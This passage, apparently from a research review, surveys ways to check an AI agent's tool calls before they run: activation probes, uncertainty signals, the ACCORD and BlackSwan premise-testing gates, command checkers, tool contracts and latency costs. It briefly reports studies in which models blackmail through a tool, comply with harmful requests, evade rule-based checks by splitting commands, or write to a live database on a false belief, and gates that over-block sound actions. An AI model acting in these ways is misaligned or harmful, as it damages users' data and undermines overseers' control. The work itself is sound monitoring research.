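| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.615 | 0.505 | 0.947 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.579 | 0.512 | 0.948 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.346 | 0.500 | 0.882 |

Two values are far below 0.5 because Gemma's samples agreed more often when the call was wrong, and Phi-4 gave higher probabilities to its wrong calls than to its correct ones. The paper reverses the scores in these cases, but a builder would need labelled calls to know that they should be reversed.

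Model size may explain part of the disagreement about token probabilities, since the 0.80 came from models five times as large as Phi-4. The failure of repeated sampling is more puzzling, because Healy and colleagues found that agreement between samples worked very well on the same collection, and three researchers worked on both papers. The samples may have varied too little. If they are nearly identical, they agree on wrong calls as often as on right ones, and the AUROC is close to 0.5.

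Output signals did better than a probe in a test with multi-step agents. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, ran three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In runs without an attack, the probe had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.70. The entropy of the call's tokens, which measures how widely the model spread its probabilities at each token, scored 0.72 to 0.80. Agreement among four samples scored 0.65 to 0.70.

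None of the differences in ordinary runs was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The test also favoured entropy, because entropy was calculated from the finished call, while the probe read the last token of the prompt, before the arguments were written.

Another internal signal is attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Noël and colleagues treated these weights as a network and measured how well connected it was, expecting it to be more fragmented when a call was wrong. Detectors using these measurements reached AUROCs of up to 0.957. But the best detector varied by model, and combining attention with the other activations didn't reliably improve on using the better one alone. A builder therefore has to compare detectors on the model the company uses, and should include token probabilities if the provider supplies them.

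### The gap between the two leading tools

Some wrong calls go to the wrong tool. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, looked for signs of this before the model writes anything. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the end of two or three example requests to get a tool vector. They then measured how similar the activations *h* for a new request were to each vector. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two closest vectors, the gap is

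*g* = cos(*h*, *v*₁) − cos(*h*, *v*₂),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction. With invented similarities of 0.82 for `send_email` and 0.80 for `schedule_meeting`, the gap is only 0.02, and the call is a candidate for checking.

There is some evidence that the models use what these vectors capture. When the researchers added the difference between two tool vectors to the activations, eight models switched to the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. At the last layer, adding this difference may only raise the score of the tool's name. But in the middle layers of three models, it switched more calls than adding a direction built to raise that score.

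The gap itself is less convincing as an error detector. According to the paper's conference abstract, requests with the smallest gaps produced 14 to 21 times more wrong calls than those with the largest, in two Gemma models. The revised paper reports an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 on BFCL for three models, with only 10 to 19 errors each. It attributes most of this result to the test's design. Some tool lists had example requests for only one tool, and the models almost never made mistakes on those lists. Checking only whether a list had examples for two or more tools gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within the lists that did, the gap's AUROC was 0.51 to 0.63.

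Wu and colleagues also used MetaTool, a test with ten similar tools per request. The models chose the wrong tool about a quarter of the time. Holding back the 30% of calls with the smallest gaps would have caught 56%, 34% and 59% of the three models' errors, but it would also have blocked 20%, 28% and 20% of their correct calls. Holding back the same number of calls by comparing the probabilities of the first tokens of the two leading tool names would have caught 53%, 55% and 64% of the errors.

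A small gap also doesn't show which tool is right. The researchers took the 10% of Gemma 3 4B's BFCL calls with the smallest gaps and switched each to the tool whose vector was closest. This corrected one call and made 19 correct calls wrong. A gate should therefore respond to a small gap by checking the call, not by replacing the tool automatically. The gap would probably be wide for the migration, because `run_command` is the right tool and the mistake is elsewhere.

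### Situation or action?

The Java example suggests that a probe can score well by recognising situations in which errors are common, without detecting anything about the particular call. The most direct evidence comes from Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*. They studied harmful behaviour rather than mistakes. They tested three methods for predicting an action from the model's internal state before the model produces it, and each method failed at least one check.

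One method's direction separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model with an AUROC of 1.000. But the direction's score never crossed the threshold in 143 contexts just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action, so it gave no warning of these actions.

The researchers wrote an unsafe passage as the start of Llama-3.1-8B's reply and read the model's activations at the end of the passage. Probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's next behaviour had an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area brought no improvement on another in five of six combinations.

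The remaining method used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B's activations, in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail through a tool call. When two prompts began with the same text, the activations were indistinguishable until the texts diverged, so the readings gave no advance sign of the later difference. Pushing the activations along the emotion directions did affect the model, but the effect looked less specific to emotion when compared with the effect of directions for unrelated topics such as cats and the weather.

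In the migration, a probe might learn that errors are common when a session mentions a live database. It would then give a high score both to an agent that had just verified its connection and to one that hadn't. Such scores could help a company decide which sessions need more checks, but not which command to block.

### Controls for a call probe

Fomin and colleagues propose that a monitor should pass two kinds of control before anyone claims it predicts actions. It should keep working in new scenarios and on new actions, and the concept it supposedly tracks should matter more than unrelated concepts. For example, a builder could train a probe on database commands and test it on payments. A stricter test would be to compare agents that face the same migration, as with truth probes.

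Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, give examples of such controls for probes that detect malicious instructions on web pages. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.998 for screenshots with a malicious banner. They replaced the banner's text with gibberish of the same length, keeping its size, position and font. When they compared 20 malicious banners with 20 scrambled ones, they couldn't establish that the probe scored the malicious ones higher, so it may have detected little more than the presence of a banner.

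A classifier that used four simple numbers, including the step in the run and the length of the prompt, scored 1.000 at detecting malicious text hidden in a page's code or in a tool's output, while the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771. The classifier had an unfair advantage, because one of its numbers was how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. The comparison still matters for tool calls, because if the tool's name, the programming language and the length of the call predict errors as well as the probe does, the activations add nothing.

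Tests of a probe also need to control for a call's position in the run. If agents make more mistakes late in a run, a probe could learn to flag late calls rather than wrong ones. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), a study of how agents keep track of plans, found that a linear readout could recover the step number almost perfectly from an early layer (*R*² = 0.998, where 1 is perfect). The paper therefore compared its probe with a baseline that used only the step number, on tasks not used to train either one.

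### From single calls to long runs

Most of the high scores come from benchmarks where each task has one clear request, a short list of tools and one expected call. In a long agent run, the context fills up with old results, and several calls may be acceptable at the same point. Yeats and colleagues say they didn't test longer contexts or conversations with several turns.

Noël and colleagues tested activation probes on requests that require several calls at once or a choice among several tools. The probes scored 0.898, 0.800 and 0.679 for three models. The researchers didn't test chains in which one call builds on a mistake in an earlier one, as when an outdated file leads to a bad migration.

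Labels are also harder to get for long runs. Labeling every call by whether the run succeeded would mark many wrong calls as right, and many sound calls in failed runs as wrong. Shan and colleagues found at least one call based on something nonexistent in 32.3% of successful coding runs, compared with 46.6% of failed ones.

Predictors of whole-run failure can also score well by recognizing hard tasks, without distinguishing which attempts at a task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks. An agent attempted each task ten times and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate, without looking at the run, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts but 0.50 among attempts at the same task. On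 a large set of repeated attempts, task difficulty alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.945 overall. Actual monitors, including probes on activations, scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task early in the run, though they improved later.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found a similar pattern in long research tasks. No measure of uncertainty had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through, but the model's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85 at the end.

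In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), however, probes predicted the eventual failure of two small models in a text-based crafting game with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.86 after a single round. In a simulated web shop, the AUROC for one model rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third. But a high AUROC across many episodes can again come partly from some episodes being harder than others.

A gate has an easier task than these predictors in one respect, because it judges a finished call rather than a distant outcome. The single-turn studies are good evidence that activations often reflect a poor fit between a call and the request just before it. They are much weaker evidence that a probe will detect that a fact the agent read forty steps earlier is out of date. Bhandari and Lingthep's ordinary runs are the closest test so far, and the probe's score of 0.62 to 0.70 is discouraging, though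 a reading at the end of the call might do better. False alarms also add up over a run. With the laboratory's false alarm rate of 34%, a gate would wrongly block about seven of every 20 sound writes.

### Giving the agent access to the probe

A probe's score could go to the agent instead of to the gate. *PaaT* (2026), short for "Probe as a Tool", lets an agent call probes like any other tool to estimate its own confidence and how likely it is to refuse a request. The aim is for the agent to notice growing uncertainty and correct itself.

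The score's effect depended on how it was used. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, agents that could call the probe complied less often. Adding the same information to the context when the agents hadn't asked for it could make them comply more. When the surrounding system enforced the result, compliance fell by more than half in small models.

These results are about harmful requests, and an honestly mistaken agent may respond differently. But an agent that is sure it is on the test copy has little reason to call a confidence probe before running `migrate --apply`. It seems safer for the gate to read the score itself and, when the score is high, trigger further checks such as looking up the server's name.

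## Can the premises be tested against the environment instead?

A gate can infer the premises behind a proposed action and test them itself with read actions, without finding out what the agent believes. Before `migrate --apply` runs, for example, the gate can query the server for its name. If the name belongs to the live database, the gate has enough reason to stop the command, whatever the agent had in mind.

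Testing premises against the environment avoids the errors of reports, traces and probes. The gate still has to select the premises to test and the evidence that would settle them.

### Missing and overlooked facts

Before building ACCORD, Jiang and colleagues examined why agents make bad writes. In some failures, a fact that the write depended on had never entered the agent's context. In others, the agent overlooked a fact already in its context and made a write that contradicted it.

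The sample was 30 failed runs from ALFWorld, the simulated household, and 30 from AppWorld, the simulated everyday apps. The agent in all 60 runs was GPT-5-mini with no gate.

| Main cause of failure | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |
| Overlooked fact | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) |
| Other | 2 of 30 (6.7%) | 9 of 30 (30.0%) |

These samples are small, so the 36.7% for AppWorld is compatible with a true share from about 22% to 55%. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose the main cause of each AppWorld failure, while a text-matching script classified the ALFWorld runs.

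Facts were often missing because the agent had assumed them without checking. Some agents found a relevant note and wrote code to process it without reading it first. One agent, asked to delete a payment card across several apps, deleted it in one and never checked whether the others stored it too. Jiang and colleagues think agents overlook facts mainly when the facts appeared many steps earlier or are deep inside a long, noisy result.

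Rereading the history can therefore help only with overlooked facts, while a missing fact requires a new read.

### How ACCORD checks a write

When the main agent proposes a write, ACCORD pauses the write and passes the proposal, the task and the history to a second agent, which can run only read actions. This checker searches the history for relevant facts, runs reads to fill the gaps, and approves or rejects the write. After a rejection, ACCORD removes the proposal from the main agent's history, adds the checker's evidence, and has the main agent try again. The checker is supposed to pass on only what it observed, so that the main agent responds to facts about the environment rather than to another model's judgment.

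In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing. An agent without a check orders the whole cart. An agent that displays the cart first sees the extra items and can filter them out. This works whether the agent believed the cart was empty or never thought about it.

All three main models completed a larger share of AppWorld tasks with ACCORD. The challenge tasks need longer sequences of actions and more coordination between apps.

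| Model | Normal tasks, without and with ACCORD | Challenge tasks, without and with ACCORD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7% → 78.0% | 42.0% → 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% → 92.3% | 73.4% → 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% → 81.5% | 63.1% → 69.8% |

Much of this gain comes from ACCORD's instructions to the main agent rather than from the gate. The instructions tell the agent to explore the environment and to read content instead of guessing it. On the challenge tasks, they alone raised GPT-5-mini's score from 42.0% to 60.4%. The checker added only 2.2 points there and 6.0 points on the normal tasks. An instruction to explore at the start didn't help by itself (61.9% on the normal tasks, compared with 63.7% without it), perhaps because the agent couldn't yet tell which facts its later writes would depend on.

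Having a model review a write without consulting the environment can be worse than no check. Jiang and colleagues tried this with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own proposal. GPT-5-mini's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 70.6% to 62.4%, and its completion rate on AppWorld's challenge tasks fell from 42.0% to 40.1%. The model often rejected actions because of its wrong assumptions about the environment.

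*CAST* trained a critic to judge each action from the history alone, and measured how often an agent completed the same task in all four attempts. Adding the critic to a trained agent raised this rate in two of eight combinations of model size and subject area and lowered it in five. The critics were small models, though, and two of the four subject areas had 20 tasks or fewer.

### Expect, suspect, test

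Oh and colleagues designed their gate, BlackSwan, to look for evidence that an action is wrong. They argue that checkers like ACCORD look for the wrong evidence, namely evidence that supports the action. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's example that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it.

The agent's own model carries out all three stages of the gate. The paper's dinner example, with some details invented here, illustrates them. The bill was $200, the invitation lists five people, and the agent proposes to charge each of them $40.

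In the **expect** stage, the model must state what this action should achieve before it gathers any new evidence: "Each of the five people who attended is charged an equal share of the bill." The statement covers only this action, so that unfinished parts of the task don't count against the action.

In the **suspect** stage, the model lists up to five specific ways in which the statement could be false. It has to tie each suspicion to a variable or a parameter in the proposed code, which keeps out worries that could never affect the action. The prompt suggests five kinds:

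| Kind of error | Possible suspicion about the dinner bill |
|---|---|
| Wrong object | Someone on the list did not attend |
| Incomplete set | Someone attended who was not on the list |
| Wrong value | The $200 does not include the tip |
| Hidden state | One guest has already paid |
| Mismatch with the task's words | The app has a function for splitting bills, but the code uses another one |

In the **test** stage, the model tries to settle each suspicion using the history or new read actions, with a limit of 50 reads. It searches the guests' messages and finds the cancellation. It then marks every suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred. A single confirmed suspicion blocks the action, so the model drafts a new action that charges four people $50 each, and this draft goes through the same stages. But after three redrafts, BlackSwan runs the last draft even if the model has confirmed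 a suspicion about it. For a live database, this is as bad a last resort as JevAct's unchecked write.

The model can't change its list of suspicions once testing begins. Oh and colleagues compare this to scientists registering their hypotheses before collecting data. They argue that a model that adds suspicions during testing tends to add only those that look easy to resolve.

### Evidence for and against an action

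ACCORD and BlackSwan both let an action run unless they find evidence against it, but they are likely to look in different places. ACCORD's checker goes through what the action requires, and its instructions allow it to accept anything the history already shows. The invitation supports the guest list, so the checker has little reason to search the messages. In the migration, the configuration file supports the claim about the test copy in the same way.

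Bayes' rule shows why such support can be nearly worthless. An observation changes the odds that a premise is true as follows:

new odds = old odds × *P*(observation | premise true) / *P*(observation | premise false).

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the connection leads to the test copy, or odds of 4 to 1. If it does, the configuration file names the test copy 99% of the time. But if someone has switched the connection, the file probably still names the test copy, say 90% of the time. Finding that name in the file multiplies the odds by only 1.1, which raises the probability from 80% to about 81%.

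A query for the server's name is much more informative. Suppose it returns the test copy's name 99% of the time if the premise is true and 1% of the time if the premise is false. Getting the test copy's name then multiplies the odds by 99 and raises the probability that the premise is true to 99.7%, above the 96% at which running the migration becomes better than asking the user. If the query returns the live server's name instead, the probability falls to about 4%.

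A checker that looks for support for a premise could stop after reading the file. It is more likely to query the server if it first works out what would be different if the premise were false.

Oh and colleagues tested how much it matters whether the checker asks how an action could be wrong or what the action requires. They also varied whether the model had to write down its answers before testing them. They ran these tests on AppWorld's challenge tasks with the model's reasoning mode off.

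| Question | Points written down first | Points not written down first |
|---|---|---|
| How could the action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What does the action require? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

The question made almost no difference unless the model wrote down its points first. All four versions did far better than an agent with no check, which completed 48.0% of the tasks, and even the weakest version achieved nearly three quarters of BlackSwan's gain. That part of the gain may come from gathering evidence before each write or from other features, such as a rule that the agent must read a function's documentation before calling it.

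### Scores, rejections and cost

In the main comparison, all agents used Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode on and had one worked example in the prompt.

| Gate | Normal tasks completed | Challenge tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4% | 58.4% |
| ACCORD, rerun by Oh and colleagues | 79.4% | 63.5% |
| BlackSwan | 88.3% | 84.7% |

BlackSwan's 21-point lead over ACCORD on the challenge tasks is probably overstated. Jiang and colleagues had not released ACCORD's code, so Oh and colleagues wrote their own version. That version completed 71.9% of the challenge tasks when given three worked examples, and the original ACCORD paper reports 69.8%. BlackSwan's lead over those figures is 13 to 15 points.

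BlackSwan also improved results with three other models. It raised the share of challenge tasks completed from 12.2% to 27.6% for the small Qwen3-4B and from 77.5% to 83.5% for GLM-5.3-Flash. ACCORD slightly lowered both models' scores. In WebShop, a simulated online store, BlackSwan raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%.

BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. Nobody labelled the rejected actions as sound or unsound, so the false-block rate is unknown. But the agent could complete more than half of the challenge tasks without any check, so many of the rejected actions were probably sound. In AppWorld, the agent only has to draft another action after a rejection.

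BlackSwan's rejections were more selective when the agent was about to declare a task finished. It rejected that declaration in 20.7% of the tasks that failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded. ACCORD's rates were 1.8% and 4.1%, so its rejections did not indicate failure. Any task that a BlackSwan rejection rescued counts as a success, so BlackSwan's rates understate how selective it was.

BlackSwan also checked the relevant app more often. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, the checker had not read anything from the app where the error occurred, compared with 11.3% for BlackSwan.

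The extra reading and reasoning makes the agent more expensive to run. On three of the four models, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many challenge tasks as the unchecked agent but used 1.5 to 9.4 times as many tokens. ACCORD cost 1.7 to 3.0 times as much as the unchecked agent.

### Omissions and ambiguous instructions

An agent can also fail by never proposing a change that the task requires. A gate that runs only when the agent proposes a write can't catch this. The agent that deleted a payment card in only one app made that write correctly but left out the others. Omissions were the most common error for every agent that Oh and colleagues tested.

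BlackSwan reduces omissions by treating the agent's announcement that it has finished as an action. Before accepting it, the gate has the model reread the user's request and list anything that may still be undone. BlackSwan left out 16.1 required changes per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. The check still relies on the model to find omissions, and a model that misread the request the first time may misread it again.

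Ambiguous instructions are difficult because the environment may contain no fact that settles what the user meant. If one guest left before the main course, no message or receipt shows whether the user wants to charge them. BlackSwan's prompt instructs the model to defer a suspicion based only on a different reading of the request, and deferred suspicions don't block an action. The charge would therefore go through on the agent's reading of the request. Oh and colleagues also warn that the gate may raise the same doubt about successive drafts. They suggest treating a recurring doubt as a signal to ask the user.

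### Exact checks

Ordinary code can test some premises without a language model. Althoubi's command checker combines exact checks with a less reliable one, and it catches 95.8% of invalid commands at a false-positive rate of 10.0%.

The test used 9,930 commands for 482 tools. A fifth of the commands were valid, and the rest fell into four equal groups: nonexistent programs, broken syntax, invalid long options and invalid short options. The shell's parser caught every syntax error, and looking up the program's name caught every nonexistent program. Neither check rejected a valid command. Together they caught half of the invalid commands, but only because Althoubi made the four groups equal. Real agents may make these errors in different proportions.

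Comparing options with help text is less reliable. This check caught 91.6% of invalid options and produced all 198 false alarms, each because the checker had failed to extract a valid option from the help text. Althoubi therefore proposes that the exact checks should block a command, while the option check should only warn the agent.

Leaving one ambiguous kind of option unjudged reduced the false-positive rate to 7.0%. It could not have caused any more missed errors, because the test contained no invalid options of that kind.

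The checker took a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command once it had stored a tool's options. Extracting those options the first time took at most 2.85 seconds for 95% of tools.

For code edits, line numbers are the worst way to identify the target, but function names are also risky. Even when the file had not changed, 12.7% of edits that named a function replaced a different function with the same name. After the file had changed, searching for text similar to a quoted passage misplaced 2.3% of single edits and 39.3% of edits with several parts.

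Althoubi's safer program requires a close match that is clearly better than the next best one, and otherwise rejects the edit. It silently misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for the looser search.

When an edit quotes the text it replaces, the program applying it can test the premise that this text is still in the file. The migration command doesn't include a premise that the program could test in this way.

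### Contracts and limited reads

A company can write down a tool's premises in advance. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, attach a contract to each tool, written

{*P*} *t* {*Q*},

where *P* must hold before tool *t* runs and *Q* must hold for its result. For the migration, *P* could be "the connected database is the test copy, and a complete backup exists". ToolGate tests *P* against a record of trusted facts, which it updates only with results that pass *Q*.

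On MCP-Universe, a test with real-world tools, ToolGate stopped 17.6% of calls before they ran and rejected the results of another 11.8%. Only 4.1% of calls failed because a necessary earlier step was missing, while 8.4% contained invented values, such as a made-up ID. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate was 57.0% with both checks, 52.5% without the check on *P*, and 46.2% without the check on *Q*.

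The check on results therefore helped more, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion. The record can also be out of date. If ToolGate had stored "test copy" from the old configuration file, the migration would satisfy its contract.

Checking the current environment isn't always enough either. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* has a model compare each planned step with the current screen. When the researchers unexpectedly changed the starting conditions, the model should have blocked 24 steps. One model missed 17 of them and another missed 6. The second model was stricter in general and wrongly blocked at least one step in 9.4% to 25.0% of correct runs, depending on the setting, compared with at most 8.4% for the first.

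If a gate can make only a few reads, it has to choose which premises to test. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, have the agent keep a list of its beliefs and give each one a priority,

*ρ* = *c* + *d* + *s* + *u*,

where *c* is the belief's importance to the task, *d* how closely the proposed action depends on it, *s* how long ago the agent last checked it, and *u* how unsure the agent says it is. The agent tests the belief with the highest priority if that priority is above a threshold. Every read uses up one of a limited number of steps.

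In a simulated world of tools that depend on one another, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31.3% when it made reads at regular intervals. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards. Leaving out *u* raised accuracy to 48.8%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai attribute this to reads using up steps that the agent could have used for the task.

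### What reading the agent's beliefs would add

These gates mostly check the premises of the action rather than reading the agent's beliefs. But BlackSwan's "expect" stage prompts the agent's own model for what the action should achieve, which is a kind of report of its beliefs. ACCORD's checker also reads the agent's history, which may contain statements of what it believes.

When a premise is on the gate's list and a read action can show whether it is true, a readout adds little to the decision. Of the three agents described earlier, one sincerely believes it is on the test copy, one has seen the live server's name but not used it, and one is unsure. For all three, a query returns the live server's name and the gate blocks the command.

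A readout could help more with premises that nobody has listed. In BlackSwan, the same model proposes the action and generates the suspicions, using the same context. If it doesn't consider that a colleague might have switched the connection when it proposes the action, it may also miss that possibility when it generates suspicions. An agent's trace or a description of its activations might reveal other unlisted premises, like the backup on a second server.

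The agent's confidence is a poor way to choose what to test. Suppose a gate tests only beliefs that the agent says it is unsure of. Song and Cai show that the share of false beliefs it can find is at most

1 − |*C*| / |*E*|,

where |*E*| is the number of false beliefs and |*C*| the number of those that the agent holds confidently. If an agent is wrong about ten things and sure of six of them, the gate can find at most four. The migration agent is sure that it is on the test copy, so this gate would never query the server. What the agent believes is therefore a better guide to what needs testing than how strongly it believes it.

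Reading the agent's belief again after a block could show whether the correction worked. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, agents barely changed their answers after seeing a result that contradicted them. An agent that still believes it is on the test copy may propose another harmful command, perhaps one that the gate doesn't recognise as a write. Asking about the connection in a copy of the conversation would reveal the mistaken belief before the agent continues.

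Readouts could also help with premises that only the user can confirm. Querying the environment can't show which script the user has in mind, but a readout may show which version the agent is about to run and why it chose that one. The gate could then prompt the user to confirm that specific version, which is easier than responding to a general request for approval.

For the most important premises, the tool could require the agent to state its belief. A company could add a required argument to the migration command, such as `--expect-server`, and have the command exit without making changes if the name entered doesn't match the connected server. The agent with the outdated file would enter the test copy's name, and the command would exit. An agent that entered the live server's name would pass this check, so the company would also need a rule about which servers the script may change.

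## How long can a check take, and what can it examine in that time?

A gate that queries the server before `migrate --apply` runs can protect the customer tables, but it makes the agent wait. The acceptable wait depends on how long the rest of the step takes and how often the gate has to run.

### The time budget

If nothing overlaps, the time of one step is

*T* = *T*(model) + *T*(check) + *T*(tool),

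where *T*(model) is the time the model needs to write the tool call. This is a shortened form of a budget by Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for building legal rules into the software around an agent. Besanson puts a strong model's share at tens of seconds, and a tool's at anything from under a second to several seconds.

A check can also start while the model is still writing. If it starts *s* seconds after the model and takes *c* seconds, and the model needs *m* seconds in total, the check adds only the part that outlasts the model:

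added delay = max(0, *s* + *c* − *m*).

Suppose the model takes 8 seconds to write the migration call, and a query for the server's name takes 2 seconds. If the query starts when the model starts writing, it adds no delay. If it waits for the tool's name, which the model writes after 7 seconds, it adds 1 second. A 2-second check that needs the finished command adds the full 2 seconds.

Starting the check early has two drawbacks. The gate has to predict which facts the call will depend on, so some queries will be wasted, and the answer will be several seconds old when the command runs.

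### Four checks on the migration

In this invented example, the model takes 8 seconds and the migration takes 20, so the step takes 28 seconds without a check. The agent has read only the outdated configuration file. The fourth check makes three model calls of 3.8 seconds each and two queries of 0.3 seconds each.

| Check | Added time | Whole step | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.0002 s | 28.0 s | The command is a write |
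| Probe | 0.005 s | 28.0 s | The agent takes "this is the test copy" to be true |
| Small classifier | 1.6 s | 29.6 s | The call fits the request and the configuration file |
| Model that may issue read actions | 12 s | 40.0 s | The connection leads to the live database, and the backup stopped halfway |

Only the slowest check finds the error, because the other three have no access to the server.

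A rule usually examines a single command. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) tested their rules on 59 disguised versions of risky commands. The rules recognised every version that wrapped the command in another one or chained it to harmless ones, but none of the three that split the action into downloading a script, making it executable and running it. The migration has a similar problem because the danger comes from a change of connection that doesn't appear in the command.

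A probe can only reflect what the model has read, so it can't reveal a switch that the text never mentions.

The small classifier is a language model with a few billion parameters, trained to judge tool calls. It reads the request, the history and the proposed call, so it can detect when the call contradicts an earlier result. It can't look anything up, and it may give too much weight to which tool is being called. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 575 errors by such a classifier. In 43.6% of the 307 false alarms, the classifier had flagged a harmless use of a sensitive tool. A classifier that often makes this mistake would probably block many sound migrations.

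A model with read actions can choose what to look up and use each result to decide where to look next. It cannot look up facts that no tool exposes, such as which script the user has in mind.

Most of the check's 12 seconds go into choosing what to query. If the company already knows that every migration depends on the connection, ordinary code can run that one query in 0.3 seconds and block the command.

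### Measured delays

Most published timings come from guards against harmful or hijacked actions. The times are probably a fair guide to belief checks of the same size, but the guards' error rates are not.

In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) timed a set of rules on 14 test calls, and the rules handled 13 of them as intended. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) timed four probes that detect made-up answers. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) compared Meta's Llama Guard 3, which labels an action safe or unsafe, with their own classifier, which chooses between running the action, asking the user and refusing. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, with 35 billion parameters, to judge whether an action matches the user's request.

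| Check | Task | Hardware | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWall's rules (Aravind) | File, shell and database calls | A computer running macOS | 0.198 ms on average |
| Probes (*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*) | Answers by Llama-2-7B | A GPU | 1.6 to 6.7 ms |
| Rules (Taneja and Weber) | Shell commands | One core of an Apple laptop | 67.6 ms (median) |
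| Llama Guard 3 (Chen and colleagues) | 277 agent steps | One Nvidia A40 GPU | 0.15 s, beside an agent step of 3.75 s |
| StepGuard (Zheng and colleagues) | Office, banking, travel and messaging tasks | A server running vLLM | 0.60 s, in total 7.24% of task time |
| Model judge (Sequeira and colleagues) | Tool calls in seven kinds of app | Two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 1.2 s, on 3.1% of decisions |
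| Safety Sentry (Chen and colleagues) | 277 agent steps | One Nvidia A40 GPU | 1.57 s, beside an agent step of 3.75 s |

Taneja and Weber's rules are slower than AgentWall's mainly because their system starts a new process for every call. The decision itself takes about a millisecond at most.

The same delay adds a larger percentage to a fast agent's running time than to a slow one's. Safety Sentry adds 42% to a step of 3.75 seconds, and Llama Guard adds 4%. StepGuard adds 7.24% to tasks that took about 35 seconds, with four or five checks per task. On steps of 3.75 seconds, the same check would add 16%.

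A longer answer from the guard also makes the check take longer. Llama Guard generates about three tokens. Safety Sentry generates 78, including a reason and, if the decision is to ask the user, a question. The decision comes before the final explanation, so a gate could start an approved command while the guard is still generating the rest.

Guards that call a large model during each check are much slower. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guards for simulated household robots. Per task, plain rules took practically no time, small classifiers took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and guards that relied on large models took 7.59 to 22.81 seconds.

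### Probes in serving systems

A probe's own arithmetic is fast, but the activations first have to reach it. Companies often run open-weight models with serving software such as vLLM, which processes many users' requests together. The software therefore has to keep track of which activations belong to which request. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in that reads activations inside vLLM, and Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes a library that can also stop a request. Khatri estimates the delay that probes add to each generated token as

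Δ ≈ Σₑ *m*ₑ (*k* + *t*ₑ),

where *m*ₑ is the number of activations that probe *e* reads at that token, *k* the time to copy one of them out of the model, and *t*ₑ the time the probe needs for it. With invented times of 0.1 ms for copying and 0.05 ms for probing, a probe that reads three layers adds 0.45 ms per token. Reading all 400 tokens of a reasoning trace and tool call this way adds 0.18 seconds, while reading only the last token adds 0.45 ms.

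The measured delays are similarly small. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Llama-2-7B took an average of 4.331 seconds to generate an answer. Reading the activations and running a probe brought the total to between 4.333 and 4.338 seconds, an increase of less than 0.2%.

Those probes read all 32 layers at 96 tokens, which came to 24 MB of activations per answer. An agent's history of 20,000 tokens would produce about 5 GB, so a gate has to choose a few tokens and layers. The benchmark's throughput also matches processing one answer at a time. On a busy server, a check can delay other requests because vLLM processes them in batches, and Khatri warns that waiting for one probe holds up the whole batch.

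A probe can instead run asynchronously, reading copies of the activations from a queue while the model continues. This doesn't slow the model, but if the queue fills up, Khatri's library by default discards the oldest activations, which might include one the gate needs. Stopping a request on vLLM also takes at least one extra token. That matters for a filter on harmful text, but not for a gate on tool calls, which can hold the finished call until the probe's result arrives.

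### When to read

A check that stops a request saves more time if it runs early. In Wang and colleagues' robot tests, Llama Guard could check either the instruction or the finished plan. Stopping a harmful request at the instruction took 2% to 6% of the time the robot needed without a guard, compared with 30% to 88% at the plan.

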